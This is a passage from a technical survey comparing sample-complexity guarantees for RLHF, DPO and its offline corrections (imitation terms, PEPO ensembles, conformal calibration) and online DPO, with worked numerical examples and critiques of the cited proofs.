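Wu and colleagues drop the penalty and simply optimize the maximum-likelihood reward. Their Theorem 4 guarantees a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when the number of comparisons is at least

$$n\ge\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{1+2/\beta}\;C_{\text{ref}}\;\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions in the class. The coefficient $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest ratio between the probability that the reference policy produces a pair of responses and the probability of that pair in the data. Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, but the single policy is the reference policy, not the optimal one. When the reference policy generated the data, $C_{\text{ref}}=1$ and no coverage condition remains. (They define the coefficient with observed frequencies,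 which would make it infinite whenever a possible response is missing from the dataset. The proof needs the underlying distribution.)

The cost of covering the other policies has moved into the exponential. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier limit on the density ratio of an exact RLHF optimum becomes

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

The unknown policy $\pi_\gamma$ is optimal for a reward between 0 and 1, so its average squared error is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the in-distribution error. In effect, the theorem assumes all-policy coverage over the class of possible RLHF optima, with a coefficient set by the KL penalty.

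The theorem contains the square of this factor, but the proof changes the distribution of only one response in each pair, so a single factor should be enough. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, list the result with the single factor. (The constant 6 should be a few times larger, because the proof uses the sigmoid's minimum slope where it needs the square of that slope.)

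The table applies both versions to an easy case with two candidate reward functions, data from the reference policy, 90% confidence and a target shortfall of 0.1.

| Beta | Largest density ratio, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Comparisons, Theorem 4 | Comparisons, single factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 53,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | $2\times10^{12}$ | $1\times10^{8}$ |
| 0.05 | 485 million | $2\times10^{21}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ |

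At $\beta=1$, the data cover every policy that RLHF could return almost as well as they cover the optimal one, so it hardly matters whether the coverage condition applies to all of these policies or only to the optimal one. At $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the summarization experiments with HyPO, it matters a great deal, but the guarantee for plain RLHF requires more comparisons than anyone could collect. Wu and colleagues' simulations don't test values of $\beta$ that small. They used six possible responses and values of $\beta$ from 1 down to 1/3, where the largest density ratio is 20, and the learner collected new preference labels during training.

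### Whether plain RLHF can avoid it

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but plain RLHF seems to need it in some problems. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, but the reward class also contains a function that gives a reward of 1 to one response with reference probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

A dataset of 11,000 comparisons contains 22,000 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the rare one. Both functions then fit the data equally well. If training picks the wrong one, RLHF gives the rare response half the time and has a regularized value of −0.43, compared with 0 for the optimum. Yet the optimal policy here is the reference policy itself, so the data cover it perfectly. (Careful tie-breaking wouldn't help in general. If the two functions also differed very slightly on a common response,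 noise in the labels would decide between them.)

Zhao and colleagues' coefficient $D^2_{\pi^*}$ equals 1 in this problem, so the number of samples their pessimistic algorithm needs grows only like $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$. This supports Song and colleagues' conjecture if "meaningful" means that the number of comparisons doesn't explode as $\beta$ shrinks. The conjecture is false if it means that plain RLHF has no guarantee at all in this setting.

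The same trade-off appears in decisions with many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies an algorithm that updates its estimates of long-run reward one observed step at a time. Without pessimism, its sample bound scales as about $1/\varepsilon$ but includes a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. At $\beta=1$ and $H=10$, this factor is about $6\times10^{47}$. A pessimistic version keeps the $1/\varepsilon$ rate and removes the exponential factor.

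### Sharper bounds for unrelated responses

Ji and colleagues work out the pessimistic rate almost exactly for multi-armed bandits, the case in which every response has its own unrelated reward. Let $M$ be the number of prompt–response combinations and $C$ the largest density ratio of the optimal policy. Their version of the algorithm penalizes each response according to how often it appears in the data. Up to logarithmic factors, its shortfall after $n$ samples is at most

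$$\frac{MC}{\beta n}\ \text{ when }\ \beta\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{MC}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{MC}{n}}\ \text{ when }\beta\text{ is smaller}.$$

Lower bounds of the same size hold in both cases, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose one prompt has 100 responses, $C=3$ and there are 30,000 samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both formulas give a shortfall of about 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.2$ the shortfall is about 0.05. At $\beta=0.05$ the first formula would give 0.2, but the slower rate gives a tighter bound of 0.1. The fast rate therefore depends on strong regularization, and learning with a weak penalty is as slow as it is for raw reward.

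The number of responses appears in the bound even though only one policy needs coverage. When regularization is strong, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner has to estimate many rewards. When regularization is weak, ties have a similar effect. Suppose 99 responses are equally likely under the reference policy and 33 of them are tied for best. A policy that always gives the same one of the 33 maximizes raw reward and has a density ratio of 99. The KL-regularized optimum instead spreads over all 33 as $\beta$ shrinks, and its density ratio approaches 3. This ratio is small, but the learner still has to find out which responses are good.

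These bounds assume numerical reward labels rather than comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* also obtains a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for a forward KL penalty. But its upper bound for unrelated responses contains $C^2$, and its lower bound has no coverage coefficient.

### Regularized value and raw reward

Huang and colleagues' case against KL penalties concerns raw reward, so it doesn't contradict these theorems. We can convert one kind of guarantee into the other. If $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularized value, then for any comparison policy $\pi$,

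$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\le\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A good guarantee for raw reward therefore needs a small $\beta$, which makes the exponential factor large. Suppose the comparison policy always gives a response with reference probability 0.5. Its reverse KL is $\log2$, so keeping the last term below 0.05 requires $\beta\le0.072$. At the largest allowed $\beta$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $2^{20}$, about a million, and its square is about a trillion. With pessimism, the smaller $\beta$ only changes the rate from $1/\varepsilon$ back to $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from its effect on the coverage of $\pi^*$.

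The choice of target doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In the four-response example, plain RLHF with 100 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$ also falls 0.60 short in regularized value when it learns the wrong reward function. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem, whose upper bound on the shortfall scales with $e^{1/\beta}/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The example's lower bound assumes $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, so $e^{1/\beta}$ is at least $n^2$ and the theorem's upper bound is at least of order $n$, which is larger than the shortfall can be.

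Zhao and colleagues also show that if the score subtracts a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty, plain optimization of the fitted reward needs only about $\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism. Reward errors on rare responses do little harm under the chi-squared penalty because they change the policy's probability for a response roughly in proportion to the error times the reference probability, whereas under the KL penalty the same error multiplies the probability by an exponential.

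The number of samples needed depends on coverage again when we convert this result to raw reward. The comparison policy then incurs a penalty of $\beta(C^\pi-1)/2$, where $C^\pi$ is the average form of its coverage coefficient. Keeping this penalty below $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon/C^\pi$, which raises the number of samples to order $C^\pi\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues prove the same dependence on coverage and accuracy for χPO.

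Zhao and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast. In a simulation with 100 responses and 20 features, the shortfall in KL-regularized value depended on the reference policy at every sample size, while the shortfall in chi-squared-regularized value was nearly the same across reference policies for large samples. The pattern was similar when the prompts were images of handwritten digits and the responses were the ten digits, although the gap under the KL penalty also closed as the dataset grew. Each method's score includes its own penalty, so the results don't show which method earns more raw reward.

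### DPO over policies from bounded rewards

Wu and colleagues don't state a guarantee for DPO, but we can infer one from the objectives. Suppose DPO chooses only among the optimal policies for rewards between 0 and 1. Its loss then matches the reward-model loss, so it returns the same policy as RLHF with exact optimization. Theorem 4 therefore applies to DPO with the same exponential factor.

The separation in Song and colleagues' theorems therefore depends on the policy class, not on the DPO loss. But an unrestricted language model can easily fall outside the restricted class. If an implicit reward varies by at most $B$ for each prompt, the policy's reverse KL is at most $B/\beta$. In the HyPO summarization experiments, the DPO policies had reverse KLs of about 45 and 69 nats at $\beta=0.05$, so their implicit rewards must have varied by at least 2.2 and 3.5 for some prompts. For the larger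 model, at least one density ratio must have reached $e^{69}$, or about $10^{30}$. A class that includes that policy would have an exponential factor at least that large.

### Preferences without a reward function

When preferences can form cycles, as Huang and colleagues proved, single-policy coverage can't guarantee finding a policy that no other policy beats on average. Wu and colleagues nevertheless obtain a positive result, because they study a different game. Two policies compete, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy:

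$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first policy tries to raise this value and the second tries to lower it. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy:

$$\pi^\circ(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta P(y\succ\pi^\circ\mid x)\Big).$$

In the game, the probability of winning replaces the reward. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the density ratio again stays below $e^{1/\beta}$. The same bound holds for an opponent's best response, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to the game.

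Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C a probability of 0.01. A always beats B, C always beats A, and the dataset doesn't contain C. If a policy always gives A, an opponent with no KL penalty can win every time by giving C. In the regularized game at $\beta=1$, the opponent's best reply gives C only 2% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives C 75% of the time, so the penalty offers little protection.

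The bound deteriorates accordingly. Wu and colleagues' Theorem 3 requires

$$n\ge\frac8\beta\left(e^{2/\beta}+\frac{4}{\beta^2}e^{8/\beta}\right)C_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate preference models and $\varepsilon$ is the loss against the worst opponent. The larger exponential arises because an error in the preference model also changes the opponent's best reply. With two candidate models, 90% confidence and a target of 0.1, the theorem asks for about 3 million comparisons at $\beta=1$ and about $5\times10^{40}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

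## Other offline corrections to DPO: imitation terms, ensembles and calibrated bounds

Pessimism can remove the exponential factor, but the algorithm that achieves this needs an uncertainty estimate for every response, which is hard to compute for a language model. χPO avoids the estimate by changing the penalty. Several other offline methods keep the DPO loss or a similar one and add conservatism through an extra loss term, an ensemble of policies, or calibration on held-out comparisons.

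### A contest between policy and reward

Three papers from May 2024 propose nearly the same extra term, which rewards the policy for imitating known responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a contest between a policy and a reward function:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+L(r)\Big\}.$$

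Here $L(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\alpha$ is a weight. The objective needs the baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons only determine reward differences. For each policy, the inner minimum selects a reward function that fits the data fairly well and gives the policy a low score. Lowering the reward of a response that never appears in the data does not worsen the fit, so a policy that relies on such a response scores poorly.

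The true reward $r^*$ is one of the candidates in the inner minimum. Comparing the objective at $\hat\pi$ and at a target policy $\pi^*$ therefore gives, for raw reward,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\alpha\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}[e_r]+L(r^*)-L(r)\Big\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $e_r$ is the error of $r$ in the reward difference between two responses. The error under $\hat\pi$, which caused the trouble for DPO, doesn't appear. If $D_r$ is the average of $e_r^2$ on the data, the first term in the braces is at most $\alpha C\sqrt{D_r}$, where $C$ is Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient for $\pi^*$. A reward function with a large $D_r$ also fits worse than $r^*$ by roughly a constant times $D_r$, apart from sampling noise. The second effect eventually outweighs the first, which leaves a term of order $\alpha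 C^2$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both of order $1/\sqrt n$, Liu and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 bounds the shortfall by order

$$\frac{e^{2R}\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n}$$

for rewards between 0 and $R$, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class.

### From the contest to an imitation term

Solving the contest directly would take a search over reward functions for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response to $r$ is the familiar $\pi_r$, and its objective value is $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus the baseline's average reward. Writing $r$ as an implicit reward cancels $\log Z(x)$. Up to a constant, what remains is

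$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as their baseline. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, also consider the reference policy as the baseline, which turns the term into a forward KL penalty. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) interprets a regularized DPO loss of this kind as optimizing against the worst reward function among those that nearly minimize the DPO loss. This set always includes finite rewards, because after a certain point, pushing a reward toward infinity hardly lowers the loss.

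In the three-response example, the policies $(0.75t,\,0.25t,\,1-t)$ all have the same DPO loss. Adding a term that imitates the reference policy contributes $-\alpha\log t$ to the loss at $\beta=1$, so any positive weight $\alpha$ selects $t=1$ and gives C zero probability. The term also introduces a small bias. At $\alpha=0.1$, A's probability is 0.727 instead of 0.75.

### Where the swap fails

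Reversing the order is valid if the reward class is compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the class and any mixing weight, the class contains a single reward function whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of their objectives for every policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this. A class of neural networks generally doesn't, since the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of another network of the same size.

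The four-response example for χPO shows what convexity contributes. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, $\beta=0.1$, and neither rare response appears in the data. Two reward functions then fit equally well but disagree about which rare response is good. In the original contest, the policy must do well under both. By symmetry, it is optimal for their average reward, gives the safe response 97% of the time, and earns about 0.50. In the reversed contest, the procedure first commits to one reward function. If it picks the wrong one, the policy earns 0.20, the same as DPO.

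The imitation term can't break the tie between the two candidate policies. They differ only in that the probabilities of the rare responses are swapped, so each response in the dataset has the same probability under both policies. The tie therefore remains for any $\alpha$, whether the baseline is the reference policy or the preferred responses.

For this reason, the two-prompt lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove for DPO also holds with the imitation term, even when the reward class has only two functions (Proposition A.1). With probability at least 6%, the method does worse than always giving the safe response by at least 1/16 if $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, and by at least $\log2/(16\log n)$ if $\beta$ is larger. The proof breaks the tie against the method. Liu and colleagues' theorem for the original contest still holds on this problem, so the failure comes from the swap.

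### What imitation may still do

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but the imitation term can still help a particular training run. Liu and colleagues point out that changing $\beta$ in DPO only changes how much weight each pair gets, whereas the imitation term adds a push toward the preferred response alone. This push counters DPO's tendency to lower that response's probability, which often occurs. It can also do harm, as in the linear example where the best response is missing from the data and probability should move away from the responses that are present.

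Liu and colleagues trained two chat models with the existing Zephyr recipes and report consistent gains over DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Cen and colleagues tested their version on multiple-choice science questions with three language models and report that it performed strongly against DPO and IPO without overoptimizing. Their data compared each correct answer with every incorrect one, so it covered all the answer options. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the method performs when responses are missing from the data.

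Cen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for linear rewards, but it contains a factor that measures how far the returned policy's average features are from the baseline's, relative to the data. Barla and colleagues note that this factor brings back a form of all-policy coverage. The factor probably comes from the proof rather than the method, since Liu and colleagues' theorem also applies to bounded linear rewards and doesn't contain it.

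### PEPO: keeping what several policies agree on

The guarantees for χPO and the imitation term assume that a developer knows, at least roughly, which distribution produced the compared responses. In February 2026, Barla and colleagues released PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), which they designed to work without that knowledge. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy $\pi_\ell$ on each. The policies share one frozen network and differ only in small adapters, so memory use grows slowly with $L$.

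Each policy trains with a slightly shifted sigmoid. If A beat B in 6 of 8 comparisons, ordinary DPO would fit a win probability of 0.75. In the theoretical version, the shift lowers this to $6/(8+2)=0.6$, as if A had lost two more times. PEPO then combines the policies by taking a minimum:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is the policy's average log density ratio on responses from the other parts of the data. The implicit rewards are known only up to a constant per prompt, and the correction puts them on a common level. The result is the policy that RLHF would return if each response's reward were the lowest of its $L$ implicit rewards.

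Suppose two policies give A, B and C probabilities of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) and (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), and ignore the correction. The minimum is (0.50, 0.10, 0.01), which rescales to about (0.82, 0.16, 0.02). C ends up with little probability because the second policy gives it only 0.01. To sample a whole response without summing over all possible responses, PEPO draws one from a single policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In this example, it accepts 61% of draws.

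### PEPO's theorem and its gaps

Theorem 3.3 concerns the regularized value in the tabular setting, where each of finitely many responses has its own unrelated reward. For any target policy and any $\beta$, the shortfall with $n$ comparisons is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{n}},\;\frac{C^*_\infty e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\beta n}\right\},$$

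where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ count the prompts and responses. $C^*$ and $C^*_\infty$ are the average and maximum forms of the target's single-policy coefficient, with the true data distribution in the denominator instead of the reference policy.

The proof first shows that the combined reward estimate is pessimistic. For a given pair, the chance that all $L$ policies in the ensemble overrate the first response is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. For the estimate to be pessimistic across all pairs, $L$ must be at least $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, which is 30 policies for one prompt with 20 responses and $\delta=0.1$. The experiments use two to four policies. With three, the bound for a single pair is 42%. Once the estimate is pessimistic, only the error under the target policy matters. That error shrinks with $n$ but grows with $L$, because each policy is trained on fewer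 comparisons.

Two steps in the written proof need more support. One assumes that each pair's reward gap can be set independently to match that pair's adjusted win rate. With three or more responses, a policy's gap between A and C must equal the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C, and the gaps implied by observed win rates seldom add up this way.

The proof's other step assigns the lowest possible gap to a pair that no comparison contains, but the training objective leaves that gap undetermined. If the reference policy gives a response once in 10,000 samples and the data doesn't include it, every ensemble member could overrate it by 1 and, at $\beta=0.1$, give it 69% of the probability without exceeding the theorem's limit of $2R$ on implicit reward gaps. Taking the minimum across the ensemble would not correct an error that every member makes. An ensemble can detect a response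 that its members judge differently, but the theorem needs an added rule that gives unseen responses a low reward.

The factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ also rules out a useful bound for language models. (Barla and colleagues compare their rate with the one for the imitation term, for which they say the sample size grows with the fourth power of $C^*$. When the baseline generated the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $C^2\le C^*$, so the second power is enough.)

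### PEPO in experiments

Barla and colleagues used a simulation with three responses to isolate the problem of an unknown data distribution. The data contain the best response 93% of the time. When the reference policy matches the data, both PEPO and χPO beat DPO. They then used a reference policy that gives the best response a probability of only 0.00025 and puts nearly all the rest on a worse one. χPO failed because its penalty treats the best response as poorly covered, while PEPO found that response once the dataset was large enough.

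They also trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, and the checkpoint with its lowest validation loss was not its best. PEPO's win rate rose and leveled off when $L$ was large enough. PEPO is the ensemble method that beat both χPO and DPO with an imitation term in the AlpacaEval 2 comparison mentioned earlier. The imitation term in that baseline had a weight of 0.005 and covered rejected responses as well as preferred ones, to approximate the data distribution. All the runs used one random seed.

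In the main experiments, these models generate text by taking the minimum of the members' probabilities at each token and rescaling, instead of using the theorem's sampling rule. The members agreed less as training continued, which pushed that rule's acceptance rate toward zero, and evaluating 805 prompts with it took about 80 hours on one GPU. The token-level version takes about 1.25 hours, but it doesn't give the same distribution as rescaling whole responses, and Barla and colleagues don't bound its estimation error. They also compare PEPO with single policies but not with an ensemble that averages its members, so the gain may come from averaging as well as from pessimism. PEPO needs all its members whenever it generates text, so it is suitable only as the last stage of training.

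### LatentCP-DPO: calibrating the reward gaps

PEPO infers uncertainty from disagreement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, measure it on held-out labels with conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. For pairwise comparisons, the procedure is:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labeled data.
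2. On the remaining labels, score each outcome by how improbable it was under the pilot policy. Choose a cutoff so that a new outcome scores below it with probability at least $1-\gamma$. With 999 held-out comparisons and $\gamma=0.05$, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score.
3. For each pair in a separate unlabeled set, list the outcomes that score below the cutoff. The list may contain one winner, both or neither.
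4. Convert the list into a range of plausible reward gaps, namely those under which the outcome falls on the list with probability at least $1-q$. Here $q$ is $\gamma$ divided by a second, larger error level.
5. Train the final policy to maximize its expected log-likelihood under the least favorable gap in each range.

If the list contains only "A wins" and $z$ is the policy's implicit reward gap in A's favor, the last step maximizes $\log\sigma(z)-q\max(z,0)$. For $q$ below one half, the best gap gives A a win probability of $1-q$. With $q=0.2$, that is 80%, however one-sided the labels were. If the list contains both outcomes or neither, the best gap is zero.

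This prevents overconfidence about pairs like those in the data, but it doesn't address the coverage problem. The objective still depends only on reward gaps within the pairs, and the unlabeled pairs come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. In the three-response example, the objective has the same value for all policies with the same ratio of A's probability to B's, regardless of the probability they give C.

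The theorems reflect this. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the calibration pairs are exchangeable with new ones, Theorem 1 guarantees that the true gap of a new pair lies in its range with probability at least one minus the second error level. Theorem 2 then bounds the shortfall in regularized value by a multiple of

$$\frac{C_{\text{comp}}}{\beta}\left[\text{policy-class error}+\text{conformal uncertainty}+\frac{d+\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{opt}}}\right],$$

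where $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class and $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabeled pairs. The coefficient $C_{\text{comp}}$ compares a policy's error on pairs drawn from $\pi^*$ and that policy with its error on the data, and takes the worst ratio over every policy in the class. It is therefore a form of all-policy coverage. In the three-response example it is infinite. The method is pessimistic about labels, but it lacks the single-policy guarantee that pessimism usually provides.

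More unlabeled pairs don't remove the second term in the brackets. Liu, Xu and colleagues construct a pairwise problem in which, for some outcomes of the pilot stage, the shortfall stays above a constant times $(1-2q)^2(\gamma+1/n_{\text{cal}})$ with probability at least 1/16, where $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration labels. In their simulations with known rewards, the shortfall also levels off above zero after an initial fall.

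The main language-model experiment used Qwen3-8B and the public dataset Nectar, with rankings of six responses instead of pairs. At matched target coverage, LatentCP-DPO's sets of plausible rankings were on average 2.8% smaller than DPO's. LatentCP-DPO predicted the preferred response in 66.6% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for DPO. These figures measure how well a policy predicts rankings, not how good its own responses are. The experiment used $\gamma=0.20$ and a second error level of 0.30, so $q$ was 2/3. At that setting, the pairwise version would favor a gap of zero for every pair and learn nothing.

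### How the loss and the response distribution matter

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyze DPO, IPO and related methods together in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. In their framework, methods differ in their loss function and in the base policy whose log probabilities they subtract from the trained policy's. DPO and IPO use the reference policy as the base, and some other methods subtract nothing. They compare the trained policy with a benchmark policy $\pi^\circ$, which minimizes the expected loss separately on every pair. They treat an imitation constraint or early stopping as a restriction to a smaller policy class.

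Their coverage condition requires a constant $C$ such that every candidate's average squared error under $\pi^\circ$ is at most $C$ times its error on the data, after centering the log probabilities. A bound on the density ratio between $\pi^\circ$ and the data is sufficient, so the data need to cover only the benchmark. But the choice of base policy changes the benchmark. Suppose the data come from a reference policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, people prefer A three times out of four, and $\beta=1$. With the reference policy as the base, the benchmark is (0.25, 0.75) and its largest density ratio is 2.5. Without it, the benchmark is (0.75, 0.25) and the largest ratio on the same data is 7.5, three times as high.

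The curvature of the loss determines how large an error in the estimated reward gap a given excess loss allows. DPO's logistic loss has a second derivative of 0.25 at a gap of zero but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so large gaps are hard to estimate. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, and Agarwal and colleagues prove a better bound for it. However, the two losses estimate different things. The squared loss recovers the reward when win probabilities are linear in the reward difference, while the logistic loss requires the Bradley–Terry model to do so. In a summarization experiment, the squared loss did better than the logistic loss, and dropping the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse.

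This single-policy condition is consistent with the negative results about DPO. Theorem 3.6 bounds the forward KL from the benchmark to the trained policy, but it assumes a limit on the log probabilities of every policy at every response. In the three-response example with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ for C, the policy (0.075, 0.025, 0.9) has an excess DPO loss below $10^{-18}$ but a forward KL of 2.3, even though the data cover the benchmark almost perfectly. Any valid bound must therefore contain a factor that grows steeply with the permitted range of log probabilities. For 53-token answers that range is at least 573 nats, because some response must have a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less.

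| Method | Coverage in the theorem | Extra models | Main extra assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with imitation (Liu and colleagues) | Target policy | None | Convex-like reward class; a baseline that the data cover | Gains over DPO on chat benchmarks; win rates of 69.7% (Llama) and 72.4% (Mistral) in PEPO's tests |
| PEPO (Barla and colleagues) | Target policy | Two to four adapters, all needed for generation | Tabular setting; bounded implicit reward gaps; a rule for unseen responses | Win rates of 76.1% and 87.2% in the same tests |
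| LatentCP-DPO (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | Every policy in the class | A pilot policy | Correct preference model; exchangeable data; bounded reward gaps | Ranking sets 2.8% smaller than DPO's; nearly equal accuracy |
| IPO in place of DPO (Agarwal and colleagues) | Benchmark policy | None | Bounded log probabilities; preferences that suit the loss | Better summaries than with the logistic loss |

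## Collecting new preference labels from the current policy

RLHF and HyPO sample new responses during training but collect no new preference labels for them. If someone also labels these responses, every batch adds information about which of the current policy's responses people prefer. The simplest such method is online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and DPO trains the policy on the labeled pairs.

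Kim, Yun and colleagues proved that online DPO can need far fewer labels than any offline method. In their analysis, each training round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch sampled from it covers the target better.

### How one round improves the next

The policies have the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$, with feature vectors of length at most 1. The reference policy has weights $\theta=0$, and the optimal policy has weights $\theta^*$ of length at most $R$. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Coverage is the feature-variance coefficient described earlier, and $C(r)$ is its largest value over sampling policies whose weights are within $r$ of $\theta^*$, so $C(0)=1$.

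Suppose the current weights are within $r_k$ of the target and the annotator labels $n$ comparisons. With high probability, training on this batch alone brings the weights within

$$r_{k+1}=\sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}}$$

of the target, where $A$ depends on $\beta$, the number of features and the range of rewards, but not on coverage (apart from a logarithm, it doesn't depend on $n$ either). The table follows this formula from a distance of 3, with $C(r)$ at its upper limit of $e^{2r}$ and batches of $400A$ labels.

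| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

The four rounds use $1{,}600A$ labels. By the same formula, a single batch from the reference policy would need about $144{,}000A$ labels to reach the same distance. More rounds would hardly help, because the distance can't fall below $\sqrt{A/n}=0.05$ without larger batches.

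The formula also implies a minimum batch size. With only $40A$ labels, the first round would guarantee a distance of 3.2, which is no progress. The first batch must be at least of order $C(R)$. The number of labels needed to halve the distance falls from about $180A$ at a distance of 3 to $30A$ at 1, then rises to $490A$ at 0.1. Early batches are large because coverage is poor, and late ones because more precision is needed. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that if $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$ by some fixed power, one can shrink the batches from round to round and finish with one large batch. The total is then of the same order as the first and last batches together.

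These formulas are more useful for comparing rates than for planning a dataset. With 16 features, $R=3$ and $\beta=1/3$, $A$ is at least 6.5 million before its logarithmic factor.

### The offline and online bounds

Kim, Yun and colleagues prove the offline lower bound using a prompt with unrelated responses and an optimal policy that spreads its probability almost evenly. In one version, the reference policy gives a single response about $e^R$ times as often as any other, so a dataset sampled from it rarely compares the others. In the worst case, any method that learns only from such a dataset needs at least order $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The bound applies to both DPO and RLHF when they use only these labels, however many responses RLHF samples in its second stage, so it separates methods that rely on old labels from methods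 that collect new ones.

When $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which amounts to bounded rewards, online DPO needs a total of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the offline bound multiplies the coverage coefficient by 10,000. The logarithm $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is only about 4.6.

The actual saving is smaller, because the first term also grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. If $R=10$ and $C(R)=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, the offline bound is about 220 million comparisons. The online bound is about one million, nearly all of it from the term that doesn't depend on coverage. Ignoring constants and logarithms, online labeling can't reduce the total by more than a factor of $C(R)/R^2$, which is 220 here. This comparison also leaves out the number of features, which affects the online bound more strongly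 than the offline one.

(Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance between weights. The shortfall in regularized value is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2$, so a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate in the weights matches the fast rate for KL-regularized value.)

### A sampler that needs two rounds

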